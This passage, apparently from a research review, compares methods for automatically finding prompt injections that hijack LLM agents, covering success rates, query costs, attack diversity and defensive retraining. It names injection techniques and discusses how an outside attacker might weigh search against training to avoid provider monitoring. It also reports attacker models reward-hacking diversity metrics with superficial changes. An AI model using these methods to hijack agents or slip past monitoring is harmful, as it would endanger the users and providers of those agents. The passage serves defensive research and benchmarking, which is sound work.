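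Random mutation is also a weak baseline, since it swaps tokens without regard to their meaning. The table is good evidence that a trained model produces better suffixes than random mutation does, but it doesn't show that training beats a search guided by a capable language model.

### How far are the success rates comparable?

A success rate depends on how many attempts it covers. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, PISmith had a 24% success rate with one attempt per case (ASR@1) and only 38% with ten (ASR@10), because its successes were concentrated in some cases. In the cases where any attempt succeeded, about 63% of attempts did (24/38), while no attempt succeeded in the other 62% of cases.

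AutoInject uses a looser measure, counting a case as a success if any suffix within 260 queries hijacks the agent. Its 36.6% on the banking tasks could therefore correspond to very different single-attempt rates. If every case were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 0.18% per attempt would produce that figure. If AutoInject always succeeded on some cases and never on the others, its single-attempt rate would be the full 36.6%. The attempts aren't independent, because the model learns between them, but the calculation shows why the figure can't be compared directly with PISmith's 24% or 38%.

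The number of tries also affects AutoInject's comparison with hand-written templates, since a template gets one attempt per case and AutoInject gets up to 260. Against GPT-5-nano on all of AgentDojo, the best template succeeded in 1.6% of cases and AutoInject in 11.5%. On the banking tasks, untrained sampling reached 17.4%, almost half of AutoInject's result, which suggests how much repeated attempts can achieve without training.

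Attack success rates also depend on which tasks are tested. AutoInject hijacked GPT-4.1-nano in 97.7% of banking cases but 48.0% of cases across all of AgentDojo. Random mutation also did much better on banking, so banking tasks seem easier to attack whatever the method. Chen and colleagues ran several of their tests on banking alone, whereas Nasr and colleagues left banking out because they considered it less realistic. Two success rates reported on AgentDojo may therefore come from entirely different tasks.

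AutoInject's utility figures have a similar problem. GPT-5-nano completed 80.4% of user tasks without an attack and 90.2% under AutoInject. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, utility rose from 75.0% to 98.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the increases to the part of the reward that favours completing the user's task.

A simpler explanation is the way they count. A case counts as fully useful if any successful attack on it also leaves the user's task complete, and training keeps searching for such an attack after finding hijacks that spoil the task. When no attack succeeds, the agent apparently also gets credit if it completes the task on any of its attempts. An agent that completes a task half the time will almost certainly complete it at least once in many tries, but it doesn't get those retries when there is no attack.

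The ablation supports this explanation for GPT-5-nano. Utility on the banking tasks was 87.5% with the full method and also 87.5% with neither training nor feedback. On GPT-4.1-nano, utility was 62.5% with the full method and 50.4% with the untrained version, so the reward may have helped on that model. Neither result shows that an injection improves an agent's performance on its tasks.

### Search with a frontier model

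In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using evolutionary search with more resources, as well as reinforcement learning, gradient search and human attackers. Most of these defences had been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but the new attacks achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

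Nasr and colleagues chose for each defence the attack they thought most likely to work, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning or evolutionary search succeeds more often. They used reinforcement learning on four defences and evolutionary search on the other eight, and tested no defence with both. The evolutionary search attacks were all on AgentDojo, while the reinforcement learning attacks were on jailbreaks and text tasks, where the goal was a harmful answer, a particular phrase or a switch to another text task. The high success rates for reinforcement learning, such as 100% against the StruQ defence, therefore don't measure how often it hijacks tool calls.

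Reinforcement learning and gradient search were both tested on one defence, a protective prompt against jailbreaks called RPO, and had similar success rates of 98% and 96%, respectively. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

The reinforcement-learned attacker was partly a search. In each five-round session, the attacker model proposed an injection, received the victim's response and a score, and tried again. The best of the five scores became the session's result. GRPO then updated the model's weights across 32 sessions on the same sample. The scores used the probability that the victim assigned to the target text, so this attacker needed more than black-box access.

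The evolutionary search trained no weights. On 80 AgentDojo cases without an added defence, it succeeded in 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, 96% against Meta-SecAlign-70B and 75% against GPT-5 mini. AgentDojo's standard template never worked on GPT-5 mini in the same test. The reconstructed search in Chen and colleagues' experiment reached 13.9% against a different model, GPT-5-nano, on different tasks. Those differences may explain some of the gap between 75% and 13.9%, but the evolutionary search's stronger mutator and larger budget probably explain much of it.

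Human attackers did better still. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios were also in the search experiment. The search succeeded in 69% of these shared scenarios, while each was solved by at least one participant.

That comparison sets the combined efforts of many people against one search run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues note that their search's results varied a lot between runs and that repeated runs would probably improve them. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

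The competition also shows how the number of tries changes a success rate. In one challenge against GPT-5 mini, only 0.2% of submissions worked, yet the challenge counts as a complete success for the human attackers. Nasr and colleagues didn't compare people with a reinforcement-learned attacker on agent tasks.

### Better gradient search in 2026

GCG dates from 2023, and newer gradient methods are considerably stronger. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, write new algorithms that search for injections, rather than write the injections itself. The agent started with 33 published methods and their results, then repeatedly wrote a new variant, ran it under a fixed compute budget and studied the outcome.

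The agent developed its best algorithm while searching for 15 tokens that would make a small open model output ten randomly chosen tokens, a task unrelated to injection. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so only better optimization can help. The algorithm built on ADC, a method that optimizes weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually pushes each mixture towards a single token. The agent combined two ADC variants and rescaled some of the gradients. Most of its progress came from combining existing methods and tuning them, and Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm.

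The algorithm then succeeded on all 50 test instructions against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model it had not been run on before. The best earlier method reached 82%, even after automatic tuning of its settings. On the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B, the same algorithm reached 84%, and one written by another agent, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%.

These results weaken any claim that training beats gradient search in general. A comparison with standard GCG leaves out several years of improvements, and Panfilov and colleagues urge researchers to tune the older methods before declaring a new one better.

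Panfilov and colleagues' test favours gradient search, however, because success meant getting the model to output the single word "Hacked", and the algorithm could directly raise the probability of that word. They didn't test tool calls, which Hofer and colleagues had found to be a poor target for GCG. The new algorithms also need the victim model's weights, so they can't directly attack GPT-5 or Claude.

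Results on Meta-SecAlign-70B show that ranking attacks across papers can be misleading. Evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time and the new gradient method 100%, while AutoInject, the trained attacker, reached 21.9%. But AutoInject was tested under the hardest conditions. It faced 32 cases chosen from the hardest in AgentDojo, with a small model and 260 queries per case. The evolutionary search used a frontier model and more queries, and the gradient method had access to the model's weights and a one-word target.

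### Where training has a measured advantage

The case for training is strongest when the victim is resistant and the attacker model is small. With the same 4-billion-parameter attacker model, PISmith beat every search that Yin and colleagues tried against GPT-5-nano and Meta-SecAlign-8B on InjecAgent, by margins too large for differences in counting to explain. AutoInject also beat random mutation against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, which is consistent with this.

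Optimizing strings one at a time works as well as training an attacker where successes are easier to find. It matched AutoInject on the 4-billion-parameter agents, and it often matched PISmith's single-attempt success rate on text tasks when the defence lay outside the model. Reinforcement learning and gradient search also did equally well against RPO, the only defence on which Nasr and colleagues used both.

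None of these studies compares a well-trained attacker with a search guided by a frontier model on the same resistant agent with the same number of attempts. On AgentDojo, Yin and colleagues compared PISmith only with templates, and Nasr and colleagues ran no trained attacker. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they retested AdvAgent. Their library of written strategies, which involved no weight training, beat it on both GPT-4o and GPT-5. But AdvAgent learns from a fixed batch of drafts, and an attacker trained online might well have beaten the library.

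## How many queries does each approach need?

A query is one run of the victim on one injection. Training an attacker model uses queries before the first real attack, while a search uses them on every new case, so which approach needs fewer depends mainly on the number of cases.

### The break-even point

Suppose training takes $Q_{\text{train}}$ queries and the trained model then makes $k$ attempts at each new case, while a search takes $q$ queries per case. After $N$ cases the trained attacker has used $Q_{\text{train}}+kN$ queries and the search $qN$. The two totals are equal at

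$$N^{*}=\frac{Q_{\text{train}}}{q-k}$$

Chen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer with 3,900 queries for a comparison with AutoInject, which may use up to 260 on each case. With ten attempts per new case, the formula gives

$$N^{*}=\frac{3{,}900}{260-10}=15.6$$

After 15 cases, RL-Hammer would have used 4,050 queries and AutoInject 3,900. After 16, the totals would be 4,060 and 4,160, so RL-Hammer would need fewer queries overall from the 16th case onward. This would still be true if RL-Hammer made only one attempt per case, which would put the break-even point at 15.1 cases.

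The figure of 260 queries is a maximum, since AutoInject stops once it has hijacked the agent and left the user's task intact. Against GPT-5-nano, it failed on about 63% of the banking cases and used its full budget on each of them. It must therefore have averaged at least 168 queries per case, which puts the break-even point between 16 and 25 cases. Against an agent that is easy to hijack, the break-even point is much higher. If every search ended after AutoInject's first group of eight suffixes, a trained model making ten attempts per case would never break even, and one making a single attempt per case would need 558 cases.

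The formula also assumes that both approaches succeed equally often, which they rarely do. An attacker that fails on most cases can still use few queries per case, so dividing the total number of queries by the number of cases where the attack succeeds makes the comparison more useful.

### What training costs

The next table lists training budgets calculated from published settings. The last column applies the formula with AutoInject's maximum of 260 queries and ten attempts per new case, with results rounded up. The methods were tested on different benchmarks, so this column gives only a sense of scale.

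| Attacker | Calculation | Training attempts | Break-even cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAgent | 240 tasks × 10 drafts | 2,400 | 10 |
| RL-Hammer, as Chen and colleagues trained it | stated budget | 3,900 | 16 |
| PISmith, text tasks | 100 samples × groups of 15 × 10 epochs | 15,000 | 60 |
| PISmith, AgentDojo | 280 task pairs × groups of 15 × 10 epochs | 42,000 | 168 |
| RL-Hammer, InjecAgent | 310 cases × groups of 8 × 40 epochs | 99,200 | 397 |

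The two query budgets reported for RL-Hammer differ by a factor of about 25. Chen and colleagues describe 3,900 queries on 114 banking tasks, or about 34 per task, as its original procedure. Wen and colleagues' published recipe for InjecAgent makes 320 attempts per training case. The break-even point of 16 cases therefore applies to a lightly trained RL-Hammer, and the full recipe would need hundreds of cases to break even.

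AdvAgent uses the fewest queries because both of its training stages use the same batch of labelled drafts. Xu and colleagues point out that a working injection can also be given a new target without further queries. But so few queries are enough only if GPT-4's drafts can already hijack the victim.

### PISmith's claim of fewer total queries

Yin and colleagues measured how many queries their attacker, PISmith, and other attacks used against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 text benchmarks, which contain 1,700 test cases and no agent tasks. The trained attackers made ten attempts per case, while the search methods averaged 48.3 queries for TAP, 43.8 for PAIR and 114.2 for Strategy. The last column is again calculated, and gives the number of cases at which PISmith starts to use fewer queries in total than each search method.

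| Method | Training | Testing | Total | PISmith cheaper from case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0 | 82,110 | 82,110 | 392 |
| PAIR | 0 | 74,460 | 74,460 | 444 |
| Strategy | 0 | 194,140 | 194,140 | 144 |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 17,000 | 47,000 | – |
| Plain GRPO | 15,000 | 17,000 | 32,000 | – |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 17,000 | 32,000 | – |

PISmith's query total is low compared with other attacks only when the test has enough cases to spread out the training queries. Over 1,700 cases, training adds about nine queries per case. Over 100 cases, it would add 150 per case, and PISmith's total of 16,000 queries would exceed Strategy's 11,420, TAP's 4,830 and PAIR's 4,380.

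InjecAgent's test set has 100 cases. If PISmith kept the same group size and number of epochs for the 310 training cases there, it used 46,500 queries before the test began. All three searches would then have used fewer queries in total, unless they needed far more per case than on the text tasks. PISmith therefore needs the fewest queries on the benchmarks where Yin and colleagues counted them, but probably not in their InjecAgent test of single tool calls.

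Two counting choices raise the trained attackers' query totals. Half of RL-Hammer's 30,000 training queries go to its easy second victim, so the defended model receives 15,000, the same number as for PISmith. The trained attackers also make all ten attempts on every case because ASR@10 requires it. An attacker who could see the results would stop at the first success, and PISmith usually succeeds on the first attempt in this test.

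Counting queries per success favours PISmith much more. It succeeded in nearly all 1,700 cases with 32,000 queries, or about 19 per success. The searches succeeded in between a tenth and a quarter of the cases, so they used roughly 200 to 550 queries per success. Against a victim this resistant, a search comes close to its query limit almost every time. PAIR used an average of 43.8 of the 50 queries its settings allow per case. The same searches would need fewer queries against a weaker victim.

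### Why AutoInject counts as a search

AutoInject trains a model, but its query use is like that of the search methods because it starts over on every case. In the formula, it has no shared training queries, so all 260 queries count towards $q$.

AutoInject could take 246,740 agent runs to cover all 949 AgentDojo cases. PISmith would take 51,490 runs, including its training on AgentDojo and ten attempts at every case. For a single case, AutoInject takes fewer runs, at most 260 compared with 42,010 for PISmith.

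An attacker can reuse a finished AutoInject suffix elsewhere, which spreads the queries used to make it over more attacks. Chen and colleagues tested this with suffixes from five banking cases and compare the 260 queries behind each suffix with RL-Hammer's 3,900. Five suffixes take up to 1,300 queries, so a fairer comparison is 1,300 to 3,900, or about one to three. Chen and colleagues also chose those five cases for their high success rates, which they could know only by running the attack on more cases first. If they ran it on the whole banking suite, the selection took up to 37,440 queries, nearly ten times as many as RL-Hammer used.

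### Costs that query counts leave out

A query can be one model response or a long chain of them. On the text tasks in the PISmith count, the victim reads a document and answers once. On AgentDojo, one query is a full run of the agent, which calls the model again after every tool result. The 42,000 agent runs in PISmith's AgentDojo training therefore require many more model calls than 42,000 text answers.

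The number of injections tried can also understate the number of runs. In the search that Ma and colleagues built for AutoDojo, each candidate must work for several user tasks that read the same content, and each task requires its own run. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists what researchers should report about a query budget so that readers can check it, including whether each query was used for training or testing. One of its checks is meant to catch cases where researchers have reported a five-round exchange with the victim as a single query. Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker by reinforcement learning in five-round sessions, so one update from 32 sessions took up to 160 victim responses.

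AutoInject calls a feedback model as well as the victim model. Chen and colleagues report one feedback call for every eight victim queries, but their published algorithm scores each suffix separately, which would mean one call per query. A full case takes about 33 feedback calls at the reported rate, or 260 if each suffix is scored separately. AdvAgent uses GPT-4 to write its 2,400 drafts.

Running the attacker model can cost more than running the victim. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes PIMiner, which uses Claude Opus 4.7 to explore attack strategies and stores the useful ones in a library. At list prices, building the library would cost about $115 for the attacker model and $20 for the victims, so counting only victim queries would leave out about 85% of the total. The researchers paid only about $20 in usage fees because a subscription covered the attacker model.

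**Graphics-processor time.** AutoInject takes about 1.5 hours on a single graphics card to use up its budget for one case, and Chen and colleagues report 1.5 to 2 hours for evolutionary search. At 1.5 hours each, 949 cases could occupy one card for 59 days. Most of that time is spent waiting for the victim's replies over the internet, so one card could run several cases at once. A trained attacker writes its injection for a new case in seconds, but training it requires better hardware, such as the server with Nvidia H200 processors that Wen and colleagues used.

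In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compare attackers at equal compute, including training, instead of at equal queries. Their own method involves no training. A language model writes an injection for each technique in a published catalogue, then revises the ones that fail with the help of a judge model. They compare it with attackers including the curriculum-trained one from *Climbing the Hill*, whose training they estimate took about 90,000 victim calls and 78 GPU-hours. By the formula above, an attacker trained with 90,000 calls would have to be used on 360 cases before its total queries, including training, fell to the level of a search that uses 260 queries per case.

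The reported average is 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt for AutoPI, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 for the other three attackers tested. At AutoPI's rate, 78 GPU-hours would cover about 468,000 attempts. Like PISmith's total, these averages depend on the size of the test, because compute per attempt, when it includes training, falls as the trained attacker makes more attempts. But with equal compute, the curriculum-trained attacker had the highest success rate on AgentDojo when the victim was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. AutoPI did better than all the other attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust victim in the comparison. Training can therefore be worth all the compute it uses, but this comparison doesn't provide a simple rule for when it is.

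**Retraining for a new victim.** If the attacker must retrain for each victim, the break-even number applies to each one separately. AdvAgent's injections for GPT-4V mostly failed on Gemini 1.5, so Xu and colleagues needed new labels for Gemini, another 2,400 if they kept the same settings. A search needs no retraining when the victim changes. *Agent Against Agent* says reinforcement learning is especially costly against frontier agents because of poor transfer between victims.

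For a developer who tests 100 cases on every new version of a model, AutoInject would need up to 26,000 queries per version. Training RL-Hammer on the small budget and making ten attempts per case would take 4,900, about a fifth as many, while its full InjecAgent recipe would take 100,200, almost four times as many. Which method needs fewer queries therefore depends on how long the RL-Hammer attacker has to train. Starting from the previous version's attacker could reduce the number of queries, as it did for some victims in the curriculum experiments.

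### Rate limits and account bans

When someone attacks another company's agent, the queries cost money and the provider may notice them. Providers limit how many requests an account can send, and Wen and colleagues warn that heavy adversarial use may get the account banned.

Rate limits mostly slow the attacker down. At an assumed ten agent runs per minute, AutoInject's 260 queries take 26 minutes, RL-Hammer's 3,900 take six and a half hours, and the curriculum's 90,000 take more than six days.

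Monitoring is a more serious obstacle because, as Damianakis and Psounis note, every failed attempt is another chance of being caught. If a provider notices one attempt in a thousand, independently of the others, an attacker would get through 260 attempts unnoticed 77% of the time, but through 3,900 only 2% of the time. An outsider who wants to hijack one particular agent once therefore has good reason to search, even if training would need fewer queries per case over many cases. Training on an open model avoids the monitoring, but the injections must then also work on the real target.

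Developers who test their own models face neither problem. They set the limits, can exempt test traffic from bans, and can run thousands of attempts in parallel on copies of the agent with no access to real accounts or money. A company that builds its agent on another firm's model is still subject to that firm's limits, but it can ask for permission and a higher quota. Outsiders also risk leaving evidence with each failed attempt, whereas developers only use up computing resources.

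## Do trained attackers find many different attacks or one attack many times?

An attacker model trained only to succeed tends to settle on one technique and repeat it. When Wen and colleagues sampled RL-Hammer, trained without a reward for variety, twice for the same goal, it wrote the same injection word for word. This repetition matters little to someone who needs a single hijack, but it may matter more to a developer who retrains an agent on the attacks, because thousands of copies of one attack may teach the agent to resist only that attack.

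Here, a technique is the way an injection diverts the agent from the user's task, for example by claiming that the task is already finished. Two injections can use the same technique with almost no words in common, and a single injection can combine several techniques.

### Why a reward for success favours repetition

Suppose technique A hijacks an agent in 60% of cases and technique B in 40%, and the attacker can't tell in advance which one a case needs. If it uses A with probability $q$, its average reward is

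$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

which is highest when $q=1$. Any use of B lowers the average, even if B works on exactly the cases where A fails. In that situation, an attacker with two attempts per case could win every case by trying both techniques, while two attempts with A would win only 60%. The usual training objective scores each attempt separately, so it gives no credit for the second technique.

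An attacker can also come to repeat one technique when both techniques work equally well, because a few lucky early successes with it can start the entropy collapse described earlier.

The entropy bonus that Yin and colleagues gave PISmith works against that collapse, but it acts on the choice of each token, so an attacker can keep its entropy high by varying its words while using one technique throughout. *PIPETTE*, the study of attack and defence training mentioned earlier, adds that the bonus shrinks just when the attacker has found something that works.

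### RL-Hammer's diversity rewards

Wen and colleagues tried to make RL-Hammer's injections more varied by adding a reward for those that differed from one another. They measured similarity in four ways. BLEU counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. BERTScore matches individual words by their meaning in context. Embedding similarity compares two vectors, each representing a whole text. They also used GPT-4o-mini to rate how alike the injections were.

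In the table, lower similarity means more variety. The first row gives the attacker's goals without any rewriting, and each of the other rows is an attacker trained with a different diversity reward.

| Diversity reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, unaltered | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
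| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

By these figures, the rewards made every attacker much more varied on the measure it trained on and barely lowered its success rate.

Wen and colleagues read the injections and found that the attacker had mostly satisfied the measures with superficial changes, a case of reward hacking. The attacker trained on BLEU changed capitalization and swapped words, because BLEU treats "door" and "DOOR" as different. The attacker trained on embeddings put an irrelevant question before a familiar injection, such as why people in ancient civilizations wore socks to bed. These questions changed the text's overall meaning, and therefore its embedding, but the part that hijacked the agent stayed almost the same.

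Training on BLEU raised the injections' embedding similarity from 0.65 to 0.72. Training on BLEU and embeddings together lowered it to 0.18, below the 0.27 similarity of the goals themselves. Injections that wrap different goals in one technique should be at least as similar as the goals are, so the lower figure suggests that the attacker had added unrelated text.

Getting a low similarity score from the language-model judge was no harder. The attacker trained on embeddings scored 0.01, although it had never trained against the judge. Replacing a formula with a language model therefore doesn't solve the problem if the model still compares whole texts.

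However, different training runs converged on different techniques. One attacker wrote politely, as if the request were routine, while another ordered the agent to drop its original task. A developer could get some variety by training several attackers from different random seeds, but each would need its own full set of training queries.

### The same words from separate runs

Chen and colleagues found repetition that is harder to explain, because AutoInject trains from scratch on each case. Its runs still repeatedly produced similar suffixes, with the same liturgical word, in a Latin spelling, among otherwise unrelated words. The most successful suffix hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash on 70 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 53, but GPT-5-nano on only two.

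Every run starts with the same small model and a prompt that includes example suffixes written by Claude, which consist of nonsense tokens and repeated patterns. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recurring words might come from these examples. They also speculate that liturgical or formal language tends to accompany compliance in the victim models' training text. They tested neither explanation. Repeating the training with different examples would be one way to test the first.

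The count of 70 is also modest. Without any suffix, AgentDojo's version of the template that AutoInject builds on hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in 23.6% of cases, or about 224 of the 949 pairs. If Chen and colleagues ran the recurring suffix on all 949, it did worse than the template alone.

The figure makes more sense as the number of pairs on which separate runs produced the same suffix. If so, the five most common versions account for up to 206 of roughly 550 successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, or more than a third.

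### Does a larger set of attacks make a better defence?

*PIPETTE* tests how much repetition among attacks hurts a developer. The study ran RL-Hammer and PISmith for 250 training steps each on AgentDyn's 560 task pairs and kept every injection that worked at any point. With Qwen3-4B as the victim, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the pairs and produced 4,282 working attacks, although its larger groups gave it twice as many attempts. The shares of pairs hijacked were much closer on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 27.32% and 25.18%.

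The researchers then retrained each victim agent on each set of attacks, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the agent to respond to poisoned content as it did to the clean version. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the agent act for itself and rewards it only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

Each retrained agent faced three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo task pairs. ChatInject is a fixed set of injections that imitate the markers that separate parts of the agent's context. The other two, TAP and a genetic search based on the evolutionary method of Nasr and colleagues, each made about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the number of pairs hijacked by whichever attack did best. Its last column covers attacks from PIPETTE's own attacker, which earns extra reward for new techniques.

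| Victim and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger set of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, and Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* leads with this result. The only large gap, between 19 and 11, is about 1.8 standard errors in a rough test, so chance could still explain it. The other differences are one or two pairs. The experiment supports the claim that more working attacks don't guarantee a stronger defence, but it is too small to show that they usually produce a weaker one.

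Lost ability may explain part of the largest gap, since an agent that completes fewer tasks for its user may also complete fewer for an attacker. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of AgentDojo's user tasks before retraining, 60.8% after RL on PISmith's attacks and 54.6% after RL on RL-Hammer's. Llama lost more ability after SFT, with its completion rate falling from 40.2% to about 16% on either set of attacks.

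PIPETTE's attack set did better on Qwen3-4B without that loss. RL on these attacks left utility at 59.8% and cut the number of hijacked pairs to eight.

### How PIPETTE groups attacks by technique

PIPETTE compares explanations of how injections work instead of the injections themselves. A small language model reads each successful injection and writes a record for every technique it finds. The record names the technique, quotes the words that carry it out and explains how they redirect the agent. It leaves out details such as account numbers, which would dominate a comparison of whole texts.

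An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. The software then looks for 32 basic techniques, also vectors, from which it can approximately rebuild all the explanations:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{2}\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}$$

The columns of $X$ are the explanations, and the columns of $D$, the dictionary, are the basic techniques. The matrix $\Gamma$ records how much of each technique goes into each explanation. The left-hand term measures the error in rebuilding the explanations. The other term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes using many techniques at once, so most explanations are a mixture of a few. A language model names the techniques, and the software merges near-duplicates. One technique is to pretend that the current task has finished and then issue new instructions. Another is to list the attacker's goal as if it were a routine item in the agent's workflow.

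To judge whether a new injection is familiar, the software finds the dictionary techniques that best rebuild its explanation. A larger language model then rates how fully those techniques account for what the injection does. The rescaled rating, called the explainability score (ES), runs from 0 for an unknown technique to 1 for a familiar one.

This score measured how well each attacker's growing collection of attacks accounted for the unseen ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first 50 training steps. PIPETTE's attacker later reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

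The score drifts downward even though a collection that only grows can't lose techniques it already contains, which shows a weakness in the measure. The researchers suggest that repeated attacks crowd out rarer ones when the software builds its dictionary. The score therefore reflects the mix of attacks as well as the range of techniques. The researchers also haven't compared the model's ratings with human judgments.

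### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE's attacker earns a coverage reward in addition to the usual reward for success, $r_{\text{atk}}$, which is 1 or 0:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=r_{\text{atk}}\,(1-\text{ES})$$

Multiplying by $r_{\text{atk}}$ means that a failed injection earns nothing for being unusual, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense.

The software computes separate GRPO advantages for success and coverage, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. Correct formatting earns a further reward with a weight of 0.25. For example, a group might contain six correctly formatted injections that all succeed, five with an ES of 0.9 and one with an ES of 0.1. Plain GRPO would get no training signal from this group because all six would earn the same reward. The coverage rewards are 0.1 for the five familiar injections and 0.9 for the new one, which gives advantages of about $-0.45$ and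 $+2.24$, or $-0.22$ and $+1.12$ after weighting. Training therefore favours the new technique even though the familiar one works just as well.

A new technique soon stops counting as new, because every 25 steps the software adds techniques from attacks with an ES below 0.5 to the dictionary and keeps the old ones. If the dictionary were fixed, the attacker could repeat one technique missing from it indefinitely. If it held only recent attacks, the attacker could return to older techniques that had been dropped from it.

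This attacker found more working attacks, and they were more varied. It hijacked Qwen3-4B on 70.54% of the task pairs, with 8,299 working attacks, and Llama on 41.07%. Some of the extra successes and variety may come from another difference in training. Each training step used 12 task pairs with six attempts at each, while RL-Hammer and PISmith used four pairs per step with more attempts at each. Over 250 steps, that adds up to 3,000 task pairs, counting repeats, compared with 1,000 for each of the other two.

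A coverage reward can be hacked in the same way as Wen and colleagues' diversity rewards, since the attacker could learn to write text that is merely unfamiliar to the rating model. The retraining results are the best evidence against this. Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the fewest hijacked pairs in all four setups, and that count didn't use the rating model or the coverage reward.

### Retraining the agent

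PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains on the attacks. Before each action, the agent reasons about whether the latest tool output contains any attempt to instruct it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The agent first practises this format on its own examples. It then trains by reinforcement learning on attacked and clean tasks, with one reward for the outcome and another for carrying out the two checks.

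An outcome reward alone can't distinguish an agent that was hijacked from one that became suspicious and stopped work, because both score zero. PIPETTE adds a signal for each token $y_j$ that the agent writes:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^{+},y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^{-},y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's model, $H$ is its context including the injection, and $y_{<j}$ is what it has written so far. The added text $z^{+}$ points out the injection and tells the agent to ignore it, while $z^{-}$ tells the agent to obey it. The deployed agent sees neither text. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with $z^{+}$ and 0.2 with $z^{-}$, its signal is $\log 3\approx 1.1$, and training makes the token more likely.

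Ordinary outcome-based training on PIPETTE's attacks gave Qwen3-4B most of its protection, cutting ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and the token signal lowered that rate to 1.4% and had a larger effect on utility, which rose from 59.8% to 65.0%, slightly above the original agent's 61.9%.

Fixed injections rarely worked on the complete system. On AgentDojo, five kinds had an average success rate of 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and 0.43% on Llama. The next table shows how many of the 40 selected pairs the two searches hijacked. Each defence ran on the model for which its developers released it.

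| Victim | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 3 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 20 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

On Qwen3.6-27B, the agent completed the user's task less often with PIPETTE's protection, on 35 or 36 of the 40 attacked pairs, compared with 39 without a defence.

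Forty pairs give only a rough estimate, since four hijacks out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 23%. The researchers chose pairs on which fixed injections had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the figures test known weak spots and don't estimate how often an attack would work in general.

The searches were also fairly weak. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to write injections, without instructions tailored to PIPETTE. Their best result against SecOPD on Qwen3.6-27B was 12 of 40 pairs, or 30%. The curriculum-trained attacker in *Climbing the Hill* hijacked the same model in 87% of AgentDyn cases within ten attempts. The benchmarks differ and that attacker had trained on some of the AgentDyn cases, but the large gap suggests that these searches can miss many attacks that would work. The researchers didn't train a new attacker against the PIPETTE agents. They note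 that such an attacker might start with too few successes to learn from, and they leave repeated rounds of attack and defence to future work.

### Is searching case by case more varied?

A search that starts afresh on each case, as TAP does, may not find more techniques than a trained attacker, even though it has no earlier success to copy. TAP's runs all share a model and a prompt, and AutoInject's recurring suffix suggests that separate runs can repeat themselves under those conditions.

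Evolutionary search includes a way to preserve variety. In Chen and colleagues' reconstruction, the software sorts candidates into a three-by-three grid by length and range of vocabulary, so a short injection can survive alongside a longer one that scores better. But length and vocabulary only describe the wording, so all nine cells could contain the same technique.

Wen et al., Yin et al., Chen et al., and *PIPETTE* all ran searches alongside trained attackers, but none measured which approach found more techniques.

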